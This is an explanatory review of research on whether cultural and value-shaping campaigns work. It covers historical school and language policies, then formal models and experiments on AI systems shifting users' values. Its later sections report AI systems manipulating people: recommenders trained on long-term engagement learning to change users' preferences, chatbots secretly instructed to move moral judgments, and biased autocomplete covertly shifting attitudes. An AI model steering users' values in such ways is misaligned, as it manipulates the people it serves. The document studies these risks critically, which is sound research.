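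In *The Origins of Common Identity* (2022), the economists Sirus Dehdari and Kai Gehring compared municipalities close to the old border. Villages on either side have similar soil, weather and distance from Paris, so a sudden change in attitudes at the border probably comes from what happened after 1871. They found that people on the formerly annexed side identify more strongly with their region and are more supportive of regional autonomy.

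This is good evidence that the history of the annexed territory strengthened regional identity, but it is less clear that repression was the reason. The same villages also changed countries four times, and Germany conscripted many of their men in the Second World War. They still have some of their own laws, such as those on religion and health insurance, which give residents a practical reason to want autonomy. All of these differences coincide at the border, so comparing the two sides cannot separate their effects.

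Prussia, the largest state in the German Empire, is a more confusing case. *Nation Building* (Cinnirella and Schueler, 2016) found that when Berlin paid for more of a district's schooling, more of its voters supported the nationalist parties, although economists often cite Bismarck's attempt to Germanise Prussia's Polish-speaking provinces as an example of backlash. Central government's share of spending on primary schools rose from 10% in 1886 to over 40% in 1911, and the money often came with conditions. In West Prussia and Posen, for example, a law gave the schools 2.6 million marks and took teacher hiring away from local authorities.

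The study follows 199 constituencies at six points over those 25 years and compares each constituency with itself at other times, which removes the effect of permanent differences between places. The rise in nationalist votes was largest where many pupils spoke no German or were Catholic, which is where one would have expected a backlash. Spending on teachers predicted nationalist votes 15 years later, when boys who were ten at the time of the spending had reached the voting age of 25. This suggests that the lessons had an effect, but spending on school buildings raised nationalist votes immediately, which looks more like gratitude from villages that no longer had to pay.

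Yet the same two economists later wrote a chapter arguing that Bismarck's policy strengthened Polish identity. It appears in Rohner and Zhuravskaya (2024), *La fabrique d'une nation*, the French edition of a collection of research on nation-building. Both findings can be true, because vote totals in a mixed constituency do not show who cast the votes. The nationalists may have gained because German speakers there became more nationalist, while their Polish neighbours became more attached to Poland. Tens of thousands of Polish pupils went on strike in 1906, refusing to answer in German in religious lessons, so the policy was certainly not winning over every family.

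### Schooling that changed people's views

The clearest example of a successful campaign comes from China. Between 2004 and 2010, it introduced high-school textbooks that were more favourable to the government, starting earlier in some provinces than in others. For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and compared students from the same province who had used different books. They used provinces with other starting dates to account for changes that affected everyone. Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought better of China's form of government and were more sceptical of free markets. These were among the views the government had planned to encourage, according to its own documents.

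The new books had little effect on what students thought about ethnic minorities or the environment, and the evidence that they changed behaviour was mixed. The students had left school only a few years earlier, and they attended one of the most selective universities in the country. So the study shows that textbooks can change the opinions of clever young people about their government, but it doesn't show whether the books changed anyone's values for life.

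Franco's dictatorship had kept Catalan out of Catalonia's schools. In 1983 the new regional government brought it back as a language of teaching alongside Spanish. Irma Clots-Figueras and Paolo Masella (2013), in *Education, Language and Identity*, compared people by how many years they had spent in school after the reform. Those with more exposure to Catalan were more likely to say they felt more Catalan than Spanish, even if their parents had come from elsewhere in Spain. They were also more likely to vote for Catalanist parties. Fouka observes that this is the reverse of the American case, because the schools were adding a language that most local people already regarded as their own.

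France's success took much longer to show. A law of 1833 required communes with more than 500 inhabitants to maintain a primary school for boys. Guillaume Blanc and Masahiro Kubo compared communes just above and just below that threshold, which were otherwise much alike. Those above it adopted French more fully, and a century later more of their people joined the Resistance against the German occupation. This doesn't show that French schools avoided coercion, since many later punished pupils for speaking Breton or Occitan.

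Nazi Germany's campaign is the most disturbing success. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) used 1996 and 2006 surveys of about 5,300 Germans. People who had grown up under the regime were much more hostile to Jews than those born earlier or later. They were two to three times as likely as the population at large to give extreme answers to a series of questions. This difference persisted at least half a century after the regime fell, although German schools, courts and newspapers had taught the opposite since then.

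Because every German child of the time lived under the same regime, the study cannot separate the effect of school lessons from that of the Hitler Youth, the radio or the war. It does compare districts, however, and hostility increased most in those where anti-Semitic parties had done well before 1914. Nazi teaching was therefore most effective on children whose parents and neighbours were likely to agree with it.

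### The model that accounts for both results

The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier proposed a simple model of how families pass on a culture. Parents with some trait, such as speaking German or being Lutheran, try to hand it on to their child, and they succeed directly with probability d, which depends on their effort. If they fail, the child copies somebody outside the home, who has the trait with probability q, its share in the surrounding society. The chance P that the child ends up with the parents' trait is therefore

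P = d + (1 − d)q

If q is high, parents can relax, because the neighbours and teachers will probably do the job for them. If q is low, everything depends on what happens at home. Extra effort raises the child's chance by (1 − q) for each unit of d. If the cost of effort rises with its square, the best choice for the parents is

d = v(1 − q)

where v measures how much they care about passing on the trait, relative to how hard it is to do so.

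Suppose a ban on German in school reduces q from 0.4 to 0.2, because the teachers who served as German role models are gone. One family cares a lot, with v = 0.8, and another cares less, with v = 0.3.

| | Effort before | Chance before | Effort after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed family | 0.48 | 69% | 0.64 | 71% |
| Less committed family | 0.18 | 51% | 0.24 | 39% |

Both families raise their effort by a third. For the committed family, this more than makes up for the loss of the school, and the child is slightly more likely to grow up German than before. The other family's extra effort is too small to make up for the loss, and its child is now more likely to assimilate. In this version of the model, a ban backfires whenever the average of d before and after it is above one half. The gap between the two families also widens, from 18 percentage points to 32. Fouka found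 a similar widening between people with two German parents and people with one.

The backlash in the example is small, and Fouka thinks parents' efforts alone may often fall short of reversing a ban's effects. She adds the influence of friends: if German-American children enjoy one another's company more when they are all strongly German, each family's effort makes other families' efforts more worthwhile, and the total reaction can be much larger.

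Some evidence besides the backlash itself supports the mechanism. The effect on names was stronger in counties with more Lutherans, whose church was the most committed to keeping the German language, and in counties where Germans were a smaller share of the population and parents could rely less on their neighbours. Fouka also presents data on Sunday schools between 1916 and 1921 as direct evidence that families replaced what the weekday schools had stopped providing. Organisations can do the same. Samuel Bazzi, Masyhur Hilmy and Benjamin Marx have shown that when Indonesia built public schools on a huge scale in the 1970s, Islamic schools expanded to compete with them.

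However, nobody has measured d or v in any of these families, so one can choose values that fit a success, a failure or a backlash once the result is known. The prediction about Lutherans is a fairer test, but it could also follow from a different theory, since a strongly German county might have had more clubs to join.

### When assimilation works

Rohner and Zhuravskaya conclude from their collection that suppressing a minority's culture usually backfires, while promoting a common identity can work if the country is democratic and includes everyone. They think the right approach depends on how polarised and how segregated the population is. Polarisation is highest when a country consists of two groups of equal size, because people can then easily think in terms of us and them. Segregation is highest when each group lives in its own region.

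A country with little of either can build a strong common identity, though under a dictator that identity may turn into aggressive nationalism. If groups are large but live side by side, the authors recommend making their differences matter less, through schools that treat everyone alike and shared experiences such as a football team's success. If groups live in separate regions, the authors think a democracy has little hope of assimilating them and should share power among them, as Switzerland does.

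Some of the best evidence comes from Indonesia, where the state moved large numbers of people between islands, creating villages with very different ethnic mixtures. In villages made up of many small groups, people became more likely to speak Indonesian at home, marry across ethnic lines, and give their children names that belonged to no particular group. This happened less in villages with a few large groups. People seem readier to adopt a common identity when it does not belong to a rival group living nearby.

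The historical examples fit the scheme less well. The authors contrast France, which built national schools and absorbed its Bretons and Basques, with Spain, which they say did not try to make its population uniform. But Franco tried to do this by force for decades, and Catalan identity survived. They also credit Bismarck with making Germany more homogeneous, although their own book has a chapter on how his policy strengthened Polish identity. Modern Germany has few Polish speakers largely because most of its former Polish-speaking provinces now belong to Poland.

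Researchers also disagree about whether severe enforcement helps assimilation. Fouka concludes from the wider literature that assimilation through schools is more likely to succeed if the goal is attainable, the majority's language brings large rewards, and the state enforces its rules strictly. *Popular Backlash to Language Assimilation Regimes*, a dissertation that compares five campaigns, including those against German speakers in Italy and English speakers in Cameroon, argues that harsher restrictions provoke more backlash, especially if the state also shuts the minority out of politics and jobs. Both may be right at different levels of severity. A moderate penalty may anger people without stopping them, while an overwhelming one leaves them no way to act on their anger. But fear can hide an identity for a long time without removing it, as the return of Orthodox identity in Russia after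 1990 suggests.

### Whether quiet campaigns work better

One possible explanation for the different results of Ohio's ban and China's textbooks is that open coercion provokes resistance, while a quiet change to the curriculum succeeds because few people notice it. This also fits the model, in which parents can only compensate for a change they know about. If the committed family in the example never learns that q has fallen, its effort stays at 0.48 and the child's chance of growing up German drops from 69% to 58%, instead of rising to 71% as it would if the family knew.

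The studies as a group support the idea only weakly.

| Campaign | Was it conducted openly? | Whose identity or views was it meant to change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ban, Indiana and Ohio | Yes | A minority's | Backlash in the most German families |
| English-only laws, United States | Yes | Minorities' | Almost no lasting effect |
| Alsace-Lorraine | Yes | A border population's | Stronger regional identity |
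| Central school funding, Prussia | Partly | Everyone's | More nationalist votes |
| New textbooks, China | Little publicity | Mostly the majority's | Views moved as intended |
| Catalan in schools | Yes | Everyone's in the region | Stronger Catalan identity |
| Primary schools, France | Yes | Everyone's | More French, stronger national identity |
| Nazi schooling | Yes | Mostly the majority's | Lasting hostility to Jews |

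Six of these eight campaigns were fully open, and three of the six succeeded. Both of the quieter ones succeeded, but two campaigns picked at random from this list would both be successes 36% of the time, so this is weak evidence that quietness helps. There is also other evidence that open campaigns can work. Atatürk's tours of Turkey were very public, and Lydia Assouad has found that the towns he visited took up more of the new, purely Turkish first names.

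The third column of the table separates the results better than the second. The three campaigns that failed or backfired all tried to replace the identity of a minority or a conquered population. Those that succeeded mostly taught things that fitted what families already believed or wanted, such as Catalan for Catalans, or French where parents hoped their sons would get office jobs. In Nazi Germany, the campaign built on long-standing antisemitism. Eight cases are few, and the Bretons are an exception, but the pattern matches the contrast between Turkish speakers and Kurds in Turkey.

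The Chinese reform may not have gone unnoticed. Cantoni and colleagues asked students what they believed, but not whether they or their parents had realised that the books were different. The best comparison may be with Inner Mongolia in 2020, where the state changed the language of the textbooks as well as their content. Every parent could see the change of language, and protests began within days. But most of those parents were Mongols and most of the earlier pupils were Han Chinese, so the two cases differ in more than visibility. A proper test, which none of these studies ran, would make the same change in two similar sets of schools and tell the parents about it in only one.

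A campaign's effectiveness doesn't determine its legitimacy. By the measures in these studies, Nazi schooling was one of the most effective campaigns on record, and it was also one of the least legitimate. The Catalan reform also worked, but an elected parliament had passed it after a public debate. Ohio was wrong to single out one group of children with its ban, and it would have been just as wrong if they had all gone on to give their sons typically American names.

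Resistance is one of the main ways to find out that people object to a campaign. Historians know what Mongolian parents and Polish pupils thought because the parents kept their children at home and the pupils refused to answer their teachers. When nobody resists a campaign, people may approve of it or may not have noticed it. This gives officials a practical reason not to declare their aims, although the evidence that secrecy works is still thin.

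## Mathematical models of slow value change under AI

Unlike the officials behind the campaigns described so far, a company that runs an AI system may change its users' values gradually over years without intending to. Nobody can yet observe decades of such influence, so researchers have built mathematical models to work out where it would lead. These models show what follows from their assumptions, but they are not evidence that the assumptions are true, and hardly anyone has measured the quantities the models depend on.

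### Side effects and incentives

In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann argued that a system which predicts what people want tends to make them more predictable. An assistant that orders dinner, for example, might do better by its own measure if its user stopped trying new dishes and always wanted a burger and fries.

Micah Carroll, a computer scientist who studies how AI systems change preferences, replied that most recommender systems could not do this because they were myopic. They picked whatever the user was most likely to click on next, regardless of how this would change the user. Such a system would show clickbait that gets a click now, even if it might make the user harder to predict next month. Myopic systems can still make people's tastes more alike, but Carroll called this an accidental side effect, like the changes that followed the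 arrival of television.

A system has an incentive to influence people when changing them would improve its score. This can happen when developers train it on results over many steps, such as how much someone watches in a year. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, which may include changing the viewer, even if nobody intends it. Developers who cared only about their users would still have to specify which changes in a person are acceptable, and any mistake in the specification could lead training to reward unacceptable ones.

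Ammann accepted most of this but answered that it depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If a company tests many versions of a recommender, all of them myopic, and keeps those whose users come back most often, the company and its software together may select for influence that no single version was trained to exert.

A company can be responsible for value change caused by either an incentive or a side effect, since cultural engineering includes effects that the company could have foreseen. A developer can remove an incentive by changing what the system is trained on, but this may not fix a side effect. Incentives are probably more dangerous than side effects as systems improve, because a more capable system will find more ways to raise its score.

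### How far a company could move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a firm could change a population by changing its algorithm. For each change f that the firm could make, one compares what every person would do with and without it, and averages the differences. Performative power is the largest such average:

P = max over f of the average, over all users u, of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

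Here z(u) is a fact about person u, such as weekly hours spent on one kind of video, and z_f(u) is what it would be after change f. If the most effective change made 200 out of 1,000 viewers watch five more hours a week and did not affect the rest, P would be one hour a week. Because P is a maximum, the measured effect of any single change is a lower bound for it. Investigators can use P to ask what a platform could do or, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) adds, to measure the effect of something it has already done.

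A firm with little performative power can only learn how people behave and fit its predictions to that, while a firm with a lot of it can also steer people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues show that a monopoly has the most performative power, particularly if it can treat each user differently. Competition reduces this power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes can be enough to eliminate it.

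That market model concerns people who knowingly adapt to an algorithm, as video makers do when they change the length of their videos to rank higher. It applies less well to changes that people don't notice. Several competing firms could also each have little power but together move everyone the same way, if their systems had similar default values. And because P measures how far people move but not in which direction, it would be high if half the population became more religious and the other half less so, even though the average had not changed.

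Carroll's main objection in the exchange was that performative power captures the effect of one change at one time, whereas values shift over many interactions that build on one another. Performative power also usually measures behaviour, and Ammann grants that a change in behaviour need not come entirely from a change in values.

### What the person would have valued otherwise

To claim that a system changed someone's values, one has to know what that person would have valued without it, which is called the counterfactual baseline. Fouka approximated this baseline with men across a state border, but there is no similar comparison group for a single user who has already talked to the system.

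Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to estimate the baseline with a predictive model trained on users' past clicks. They tested the idea on simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. Users chose more consistently at some points than at others, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences toward those points. The baseline was the preferences users would have developed if the recommender had shown them items at random.

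They then scored the choices each recommender had led users to make by three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have had under the random recommender.

| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By baseline preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained on long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
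| The same, with a penalty for shifting users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system trained on long-term engagement did very well when judged by the preferences it had produced in people. Judged by the preferences they would otherwise have had, its choices had negative value. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. However, Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and they say that not every real setting will do so.

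A random recommender is also a strange stand-in for having no recommender, since watching random videos would change people too. The baseline is even harder to define for a chatbot. Someone who could not ask Claude whether to leave her husband might ask her sister or a priest, and either would influence her. Once most people use chatbots, even someone who has never used one gets advice from friends who have, so researchers can no longer observe what an uninfluenced person would value.

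Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general model in which what a person approves of at each step is represented as a reward function that can change. A system influences the person if the likely course of those changes differs from what it would have been had the system done nothing. Good teaching counts as influence by this definition, so saying that a system influences someone is not a criticism of it.

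In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. The total is zero over two steps and 100 over three, so a system trained to please Bob at each moment does best by converting him if it runs for at least three steps. They also prove a more general result for people who can change irreversibly from one set of preferences to another. If the system can please them even slightly better on average after the change, then over a long enough period every optimal strategy causes the change.

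Training on shorter periods removes some of these incentives but adds others, because the benefit of clickbait is immediate and the loss of trust comes later. Carroll and colleagues therefore compared eight rules about whose preferences should count. Under a rule that uses a person's initial preferences, a therapy chatbot would keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that its user might have come to question. Under one that uses their final preferences, the system is free to shape those preferences. The counterfactual baseline avoids some of this, but leaves no room for the system to help people become better than they would have been without it. The most cautious rule lets the system act only in ways that every possible version of the person would prefer to inaction, which in Bob's case means doing nothing. All eight rules either allowed influence that most people would object to or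 forbade nearly everything.

They also point out that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence looks good. If the system got Bob to practise the piano, which he hated at first but later would not give up, the scores could be identical. A record of what Bob approved of, and when, can't distinguish an education from a change in values he should resent. This supports Ammann's view that legitimacy depends on how much people direct the change themselves, which none of these scores measure.

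### Assistants that hold people to their past

These models follow one person at a time. In July 2026, three researchers at Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, published a model of a whole population in which everyone has a personal assistant. It has three main quantities:

- V is what the person values.
- M is the assistant's estimate of V, built up from past conversations.
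- E is the set of values that would serve the person best in the society around them.

Each is a point in a space of 60 dimensions, 40 of them shared by everyone and 20 specific to a community. At every step, the assistant's estimate moves part of the way towards the person:

new M = M + λ(V − M)

The person's values move under four influences:

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + s(average of neighbours − V) + a small random change

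The parameter λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user, and α, which the paper calls alignment strength, is how strongly the assistant pulls. The parameter w is how fast people learn from their own experience of society, and s is how strongly their friends pull. Because M is built from the past, the assistant always pulls towards what the person used to value. E drifts slowly, as it might when a population ages, or jumps after a shock such as a new technology.

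If E drifts at a steady speed v, people end up following it at a fixed distance. The size of this lag takes only a few steps to work out. The assistant updates by a fraction λ of its distance from the user, so to keep up it must trail by v/λ. From there it pulls the user back with a force of αv/λ. To keep pace with society, the user's own learning has to supply the speed v and also cancel that pull, so w times the lag must equal v + αv/λ. Therefore

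lag = (α + λ) / (λw) × v

Tomašev and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and w to 0.05 by default. The last column below comes from solving the same equations for a sudden jump in E.

| Assistant's pull (α) | Lag, as a multiple of drift speed | Steps to make up half of a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 80 |

A lag of 120 times the drift speed means that people hold the values that suited their society 120 steps ago. The error grows with every increase in α, so within this model any fixed amount of pull is worse than none. Users keep using the assistant because they use it less only when it misreads their values. At the default drift of 0.002 per step, the assistant trails them by only 0.02, which keeps usage above 99% by the paper's formula. The paper calls this a trust trap, in which person and assistant agree with each other but are both out of date.

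The paper calls these results value lock-in, which slightly overstates them. In the steady case, people's values still change exactly as fast as society does, but with a delay. In one simulation, a strongly influenced population appeared stuck after a severe shock, but the run ended 120 steps after the shock. Under the equations, a population with α at 0.5 would still have about 37% of the gap left at that point and would continue to close it. The paper also proves that the system always settles eventually.

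Real slowing appears when society's best values partly depend on what people already value, as laws and institutions do. If κ is how strongly E follows the population's average, the speed of change for everyone becomes

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

When κ equals w and λ is 0.1, society changes at 1/2 of its original speed with no assistants, 1/3 when α is 0.1, and 1/7 when α is 0.5. Society is then much closer to lock-in, although the speed never reaches zero.

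The finding that any pull does harm comes largely from the model's assumption that an assistant can only remind people of who they were, not tell them anything new. If an assistant also doubled the speed at which people learn about the world, raising w to 0.1, then with α at 0.1 the lag would fall from 40 back to 20, the same as without an assistant. But in an extension of the model, assistants also filter what people see of society, and if half of what they saw of it came through this filter, the lag would rise from 40 to 90. The model therefore can't show whether assistants hold values back, because that depends on whether they inform people better than they anchor them.

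Another extension is closer to cultural engineering. Here the developer trains every assistant partly towards one fixed set of values, such as a company constitution. Imagine two communities whose own circumstances favour +1 and −1 on some question, and a developer whose position is 0. They settle at plus and minus

w / (w + c + 2s), where c = αk / (λ + k)

and k is how strongly the developer's values pull on the assistant. If the communities have no contact, s is zero. With w at 0.05 and the other three numbers at 0.1, they end up at +0.5 and −0.5, so half of the difference between them has gone although they have never met. If α rises to 0.5, they end up at about +0.17 and −0.17. A personal assistant's pull disappears once society stops changing, because its picture of the user catches up. The developer's pull is permanent.

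### Whether the best-adapted values are the best ones

All of these results measure people against E. If E defines good values, a minority that gives up its language after the state has made the language useless counts as well adapted, and the families who keep speaking it count as maladapted.

The model does give each community its own best setting on 20 of the dimensions, so communities lose by converging on a single average. Tomašev and colleagues show that the average loss equals the variance of the best settings. If life in inner Finnmark rewarded Sámi ways, Sámi families who took on Norwegian ones would count as worse off. But the equations don't specify what determines a community's best setting, which Norway tried to change through its schools and its land law. Once a government has succeeded in changing that setting, E, the same families count as better off for following it, so the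 loss would appear in the model only while the campaign was unfinished.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish adaptive from harmful change, and that an assistant which holds people to their old values might protect them if their society were abandoning human rights. Their proposed remedy, adaptive alignment, makes this problem worse. It lowers α when a user's values are far from E and raises it again once the user has caught up. In their simulation of a shock, this freed people who would otherwise have stayed behind. But a German who hated the regime in 1935 was also far from the values her society rewarded, and an assistant following this rule would have stopped supporting her old values just when she needed support. Someone, presumably the company, would also have to estimate E for the assistant.

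### A crowd that learns from its own echo

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled a different route to lock-in, through double counting. In their model, several users each try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes her own observations and consults a language model, which pools all the users' beliefs to form its estimate. She treats the answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what she and others already believed. This makes her more confident, and because the language model's estimate draws on her beliefs, its next answer conveys still more confidence.

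Let n be the number of users, a the weight the system gives to each user's belief, and b the weight each user gives to the system's. If n × a × b is at most 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the probability that everyone reaches the truth is zero, because feedback between the users and the system amplifies old beliefs faster than new observations can correct them. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are just above 0.1.

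Qiu and colleagues warn against concluding that a system with a billion users would almost inevitably meet the condition, since each person's opinion counts for less as a group grows. If the system treats the whole crowd as one average person, a is 1/n and the condition becomes b greater than 1. Lock-in then requires people to trust the system more than their own judgment, which is a much stronger assumption. Applied to values, the model suggests that a population could become very sure of whatever position happened to lead early on. It cannot show that the position is an error, because a question such as how much a grown child owes an ailing parent has no correct figure as its answer.

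The researchers also ran a simulation in ordinary language. A small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, simulated 100 people with opinions taken from an internet debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. Another copy acted as an authority that summarised the group's views and reported them back. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and a language model given such an instruction may defer much more readily than a person would.

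Of the researchers behind these models, only Qiu and colleagues also compared theirs with records of real use. In about 740,000 ChatGPT conversations, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, by their main measure, turned downwards after each of three version changes. Over the whole period, however, it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred. What people type into a chatbot also depends on what they are using it for, so a drop in variety need not mean that their values became more alike.

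### A budget for influence

If some influence is unavoidable, one could limit its amount. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes such a limit as one of five conditions on AI systems. This bounded-influence condition compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under some baseline, and limits the difference at each step and in total over the whole period.

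Small changes add up, so a budget for total change is needed as well as a limit on each conversation. Suppose each conversation may shift a person's values by at most 0.01 on some scale. If 100 conversations each shift them by the full amount in the same direction, the total change is 1.0, without any conversation breaking the limit. A total budget of 0.2 would stop the process after 20 conversations.

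This is a simplified version. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as the "maximum permitted single-step shift", but their formula applies it to the person's whole distance from the baseline at each step, and the budget adds up those distances over time. Taken literally, the formula means that someone who moved by 0.01 once and then stayed there would use up a budget of 0.2 in 20 steps. That might be a sensible way to penalise lasting changes, but it is a different rule from capping each shift, and a regulator would have to choose between them.

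Limiting how far each person's values can shift does not limit the shift in a population. If the limit is 0.2 standard deviations and everyone reaches it in the same direction, a 45% minority becomes a majority. Children would also start with a new limit, measured from a baseline that their parents' conversations had already shifted. A population's values could therefore move much further over several generations than any one person's were allowed to. To prevent this, someone would have to track the average direction of change across all users, and perhaps across companies.

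Choosing a baseline also requires judgment. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor instead of with no help. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, since the aim may be to move people away from those preferences. Under a budget, an hour that weakens a prejudice counts the same as an hour that strengthens it.

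### The numbers that are missing

Nobody has measured α, λ or w for real people. A step in the DeepMind model also has no defined length, so a lag of 120 steps could mean four months if each step is a day, or 120 years if each is a year. The model leaves out generational replacement because its population never ages or dies.

How fast influence fades matters most. Suppose each of a thousand weekly conversations moves a user's values by 0.01 standard deviations in the same direction. If nothing faded, her values would move by ten standard deviations, which is absurd, so the influence must fade or meet resistance. If 5% of the accumulated shift wore off between conversations, the total would level off at 0.2. If only 0.5% wore off, it would approach 2, enough to turn a typical member of a society into one of its most extreme. An experiment that measured values only once, right after a single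 conversation, would give the same result in all three cases.

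## Controlled experiments on AI and people's values

Randomised experiments can supply some of the missing numbers, though so far only for periods of minutes to months. Researchers randomly assign people to different systems, so if the groups' values differ afterwards, the system is the likely cause. In some experiments, researchers secretly instructed the AI to change people's minds. In others, they instructed it to stay neutral, which is closer to what most users encounter.

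### A chatbot with orders to change moral judgments

Teng and colleagues tried hardest to change participants' judgments. Their 53 participants in Hong Kong, whose average age was 23, each read eight short scenes, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler, or a father requiring his son to become an airline pilot like him. For each scene, they rated how immoral it was, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again. In half of the rounds, the chatbot discussed the scene, with secret instructions to lower any rating above five and raise any rating below it. In the other half, it made small talk, for example about cats and dogs.

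Ratings the chatbot tried to raise rose from 3.19 to 4.44 on average, and those it tried to lower fell from 7.49 to 7.10, while ratings after small talk stayed at 5.40. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the same scenes again, and the averages had moved slightly further, to 4.67 and 6.97. All these averages come from only 26 of these 47 people, because the other 21 had rated none of the scenes they discussed below five.

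The paper's effect sizes are much larger than expected from these averages, and the largest is given as 2.069 in the abstract but 2.269 in the results. Neither can be right as an ordinary d for repeated ratings. With 26 people, a d of 2.269 would give a p-value (the probability of a difference this large arising by chance) of less than one in a billion, but the paper gives 0.008. The numbers are consistent if Teng and colleagues mistakenly reported the standard deviation of people's changes instead of dividing the average change by it. The 0.735 for the lenient shift seems to come from the same mistake, though a different choice of denominator might have explained that figure on its own.

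| Direction of the push | Measured | Average change | Reported d | d after doing the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | Right after | 1.25 | 1.576 | 0.79 |
| Stricter | Two weeks later | 1.48 | 2.269 | 0.65 |
| More lenient | Right after | 0.39 | 0.735 | 0.54 |
| More lenient | Two weeks later | 0.53 | 1.038 | 0.51 |

The values in the last column closely match the paper's p-values. They are still substantial, but they do not support the paper's claim that the effect strengthened over the two weeks.

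Another problem with the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where they tend to drift anyway. Someone who judges a scene unusually harshly one day will probably judge it more mildly on another, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Teng and colleagues checked for this and found that when people had made small talk, their high ratings did not fall within the five minutes, so drift does not explain the immediate change. Over the next two weeks those ratings did fall, while the ratings of scenes the chatbot had discussed hardly moved. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two sets of scenes also narrowed, so part of the two-week shift would have happened without persuasion.

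Small talk is also a weak comparison, because five minutes of thinking about the teacher with the ruler might moderate anyone's view, whoever they discussed it with. If participants' underlying values had moved, one might expect them to change their minds about how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved, but they did not reliably do so. Teng and colleagues reply that they had instructed the chatbot to change only the ratings of immorality.

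### Autocomplete that takes a side

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested an AI that favored one side of an issue but did not argue for it in conversation. In two experiments with 2,582 people in total, participants wrote short essays on public issues while an assistant suggested how their sentences might continue. They could accept a suggestion by pressing the tab key.

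In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote alone, some had an AI assistant that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect.

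The second experiment used a more capable model and four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Its 1,097 participants had stated their opinions weeks earlier, so the researchers could measure how each person's views changed. The assistant leaned left on some topics and right on others. People who used it shifted towards its position in both directions, while the views of those without it did not shift.

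The researchers do not know why writing with the assistant has this effect. People may infer what they think from what they have just written, or adjust their opinions to avoid contradicting their own essay. The suggestions may also simply have kept one side's arguments in people's minds. This last explanation best fits the finding that attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions.

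All of these results concern opinions, which can shift without any change in values.

### A neutral thinking partner

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values directly with a questionnaire developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It describes people by what is important to each, such as success or tradition. Respondents rate how much each person resembles them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The full version has 57 descriptions covering 19 values.

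Schwartz arranged these values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. In its four parts, openness to change (independence and new experiences) is opposite conservation (tradition and security), and self-enhancement (achievement and power) is opposite self-transcendence (concern for other people and the wider world). Some respondents rate everything highly, so researchers subtract each person's average rating from her scores to see how much weight she gives each value compared with the rest. Rahman and colleagues combined openness to change and self-enhancement into "personal focus", and conservation and self-transcendence into "social focus". They used the difference between the two as their main measure.

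In one experiment, 200 American adults read three real dilemmas posted on Reddit. In one dilemma, someone has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner likes the city they live in. After reading each dilemma, participants wrote advice and filled in a different third of a questionnaire. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed text, also written by AI, that set out the considerations. The chatbots were instructed not to recommend anything or settle the question, and their instructions named no values.

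Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a chatbot moved towards personal focus.

| Chatbot | Shift on the questionnaire's scale | d |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Nearly all of the shift came from self-enhancement, as people gave achievement and power more weight than before. Their ratings of concern for others hardly fell. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences between people who had talked to a chatbot and the readers ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. About a third of this narrowing came from the readers drifting towards personal focus, so the chatbot users had not quite returned to where they began.

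Three companies' systems shifted people's values in the same direction without being instructed to. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models lean towards values common in rich Western countries, as earlier tests of their output have found. But the fixed text came from the same three models and did not have this effect. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, and the extra thinking might have been enough to cause the shift. Comparison with a group that spent the same time thinking alone or talking to a person would help settle this.

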